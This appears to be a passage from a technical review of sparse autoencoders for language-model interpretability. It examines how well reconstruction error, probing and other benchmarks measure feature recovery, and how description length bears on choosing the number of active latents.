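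Because mixing can help both designs, lower error suggests a better design only if both mix to a similar extent. The results of Korznikov and colleagues show that error can be a poor guide to how much designs differ in mixing. On their uneven data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. On *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best despite explaining less of the variance.

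Reconstruction error can be just as misleading when too many latents are active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features well. With $k = 4$, the SAEs found all 22. Raising $k$ from 6 to 13 cut the reconstruction loss by a factor of five, but the share of features found fell from 53% to 11%.

Similarly, on GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 in Huang and colleagues' largest dictionary cut the error by a third but made rare latents less stable under paraphrase. The share of activations with a near-tie at the cut-off rose from 10% to 54%, so small changes in wording could more easily swap one latent for another. By this test, $k = 32$ is better than 128, whereas the probing results on Gemma and Llama favour about 200. The models and dictionaries differ, but the tests also measure different things. A probe can combine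 several latents and ignore weak activity, while the paraphrase test counts every latent that drops out.

### Tests of the latents themselves

Artificial data with known features allow the most direct test. *SynthSAEBench* measures whether an SAE's directions are right and whether each latent is active when its feature is present. Raising the average L0 makes latents miss their features less often but activate more often when the feature is absent. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct answers, so there is room for improvement even with perfectly linear features. The benchmark did not include plain TopK. Its results also depend on how closely the artificial data resemble a language model's activations, and nobody knows how many features or which correlations to copy.

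*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used this artificial data to check tests designed for real models. Sparse probing was the most reliable. With 16 latents, its scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the accuracy of the learned directions on most kinds of task. It was a worse guide to whether latents were active at the right times, because a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent. This is a drawback when choosing how many latents should be active. On simple tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 99%, so probing also stops distinguishing good SAEs from better ones.

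Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) did much worse. With ten latents switched off, TPP scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the directions, and a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. Both scores could fall as training continued. SoftSAE's better results than TopK on these two tests are therefore weak evidence that predicting the number of active latents helps.

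SoftSAE has lower absorption than TopK at most targets, which counts in its favour, but an SAE could avoid absorption and still mix features that merely tend to occur together.

Another check is whether the same latents appear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a finding that only about 30% do. A latent that appears in only one run may result from that run's random start. But recurring latents can still be wrong, because SAEs can mix features that are correlated in the data, and those correlations are the same in every run.

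Korznikov and colleagues tested the tests by comparing trained SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. In their most successful handicap, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They quote these results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Trained SAEs | Handicapped SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
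| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They conclude that good scores don't prove an SAE has found real features. The handicap still leaves plenty of room for learning, though, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. With directions completely frozen, the variance explained fell to 0.58, but probing with a single latent still matched the trained SAE in one comparison (0.70 for both). With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will predict a given concept by chance. A difference of one or two points between TopK and an adaptive rule on such a test is therefore weak evidence about which one's latents are closer to real features.

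### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the count by how concisely an SAE describes activations. Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. The message has to name each active latent and give its value. If the dictionary has $D$ latents and each value takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

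bits. Activating fewer latents shortens the message, but keeping the same error with fewer usually takes a larger dictionary, which makes each name longer. Among SAEs with the same error, Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the one with the shortest message.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, identifying each active latent takes 14.6 bits and the whole message takes 1,405. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate a message length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. Even with the corrected figure, the GPT-2 SAE has the shortest message of the three.

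In a comparison of SAEs with equal error on handwritten digits, those with few active latents and a large dictionary learned something close to whole digits, while those with many active latents learned small fragments. SAEs in between gave the shortest description, and their latents resembled pen strokes.

Description length can also favour a higher count than sparsity alone would. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, always at the same strength. An SAE could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version never activates more than one at a time, so it always has the lower average L0. With an efficient code, a latent active with probability $p$ costs $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per token, which gives:

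| How often A and B occur together | Two latents: average L0, bits | Three latents: average L0, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (unrelated) | 0.20, 0.94 | 0.19, 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens (closely linked) | 0.20, 0.94 | 0.12, 0.69 |

The two separate latents give a shorter description when A and B are unrelated, but the combined latent gives a shorter one when A and B usually occur together, even if the model represents them separately. Using description length therefore reduces the reward for merging features but doesn't remove it.

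Minimizing description length doesn't prevent tiling either. In the earlier circle example, with $B$ bits per value, four directions with two active latents need $2(B+2)$ bits, while 32 directions with one active latent need $B+5$. At $B=3$, the two versions have about the same error, but the first needs 10 bits and the second needs 8. The tiled version is therefore shorter, although it cuts one continuous circle into 32 pieces.

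Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, so it can't choose the average for a dictionary of fixed size, where changing the average also changes the error. The method also requires training many SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest adding the description length to the training loss instead.

Description length gives some support to varying the number of active latents per token rather than fixing it. Stating the number takes at most 7 bits for counts up to 128, which is negligible in a 1,400-bit message. Under the simple formula, each additional latent adds the same number of bits on every token, which matches the single penalty that JumpReLU and BatchTopK apply. An efficient code would change this slightly, because naming a latent that is active on one token in ten takes about 3 bits, while naming one that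 is active on one token in 10,000 takes about 13. A rare latent would therefore have to remove more error to be worth activating.
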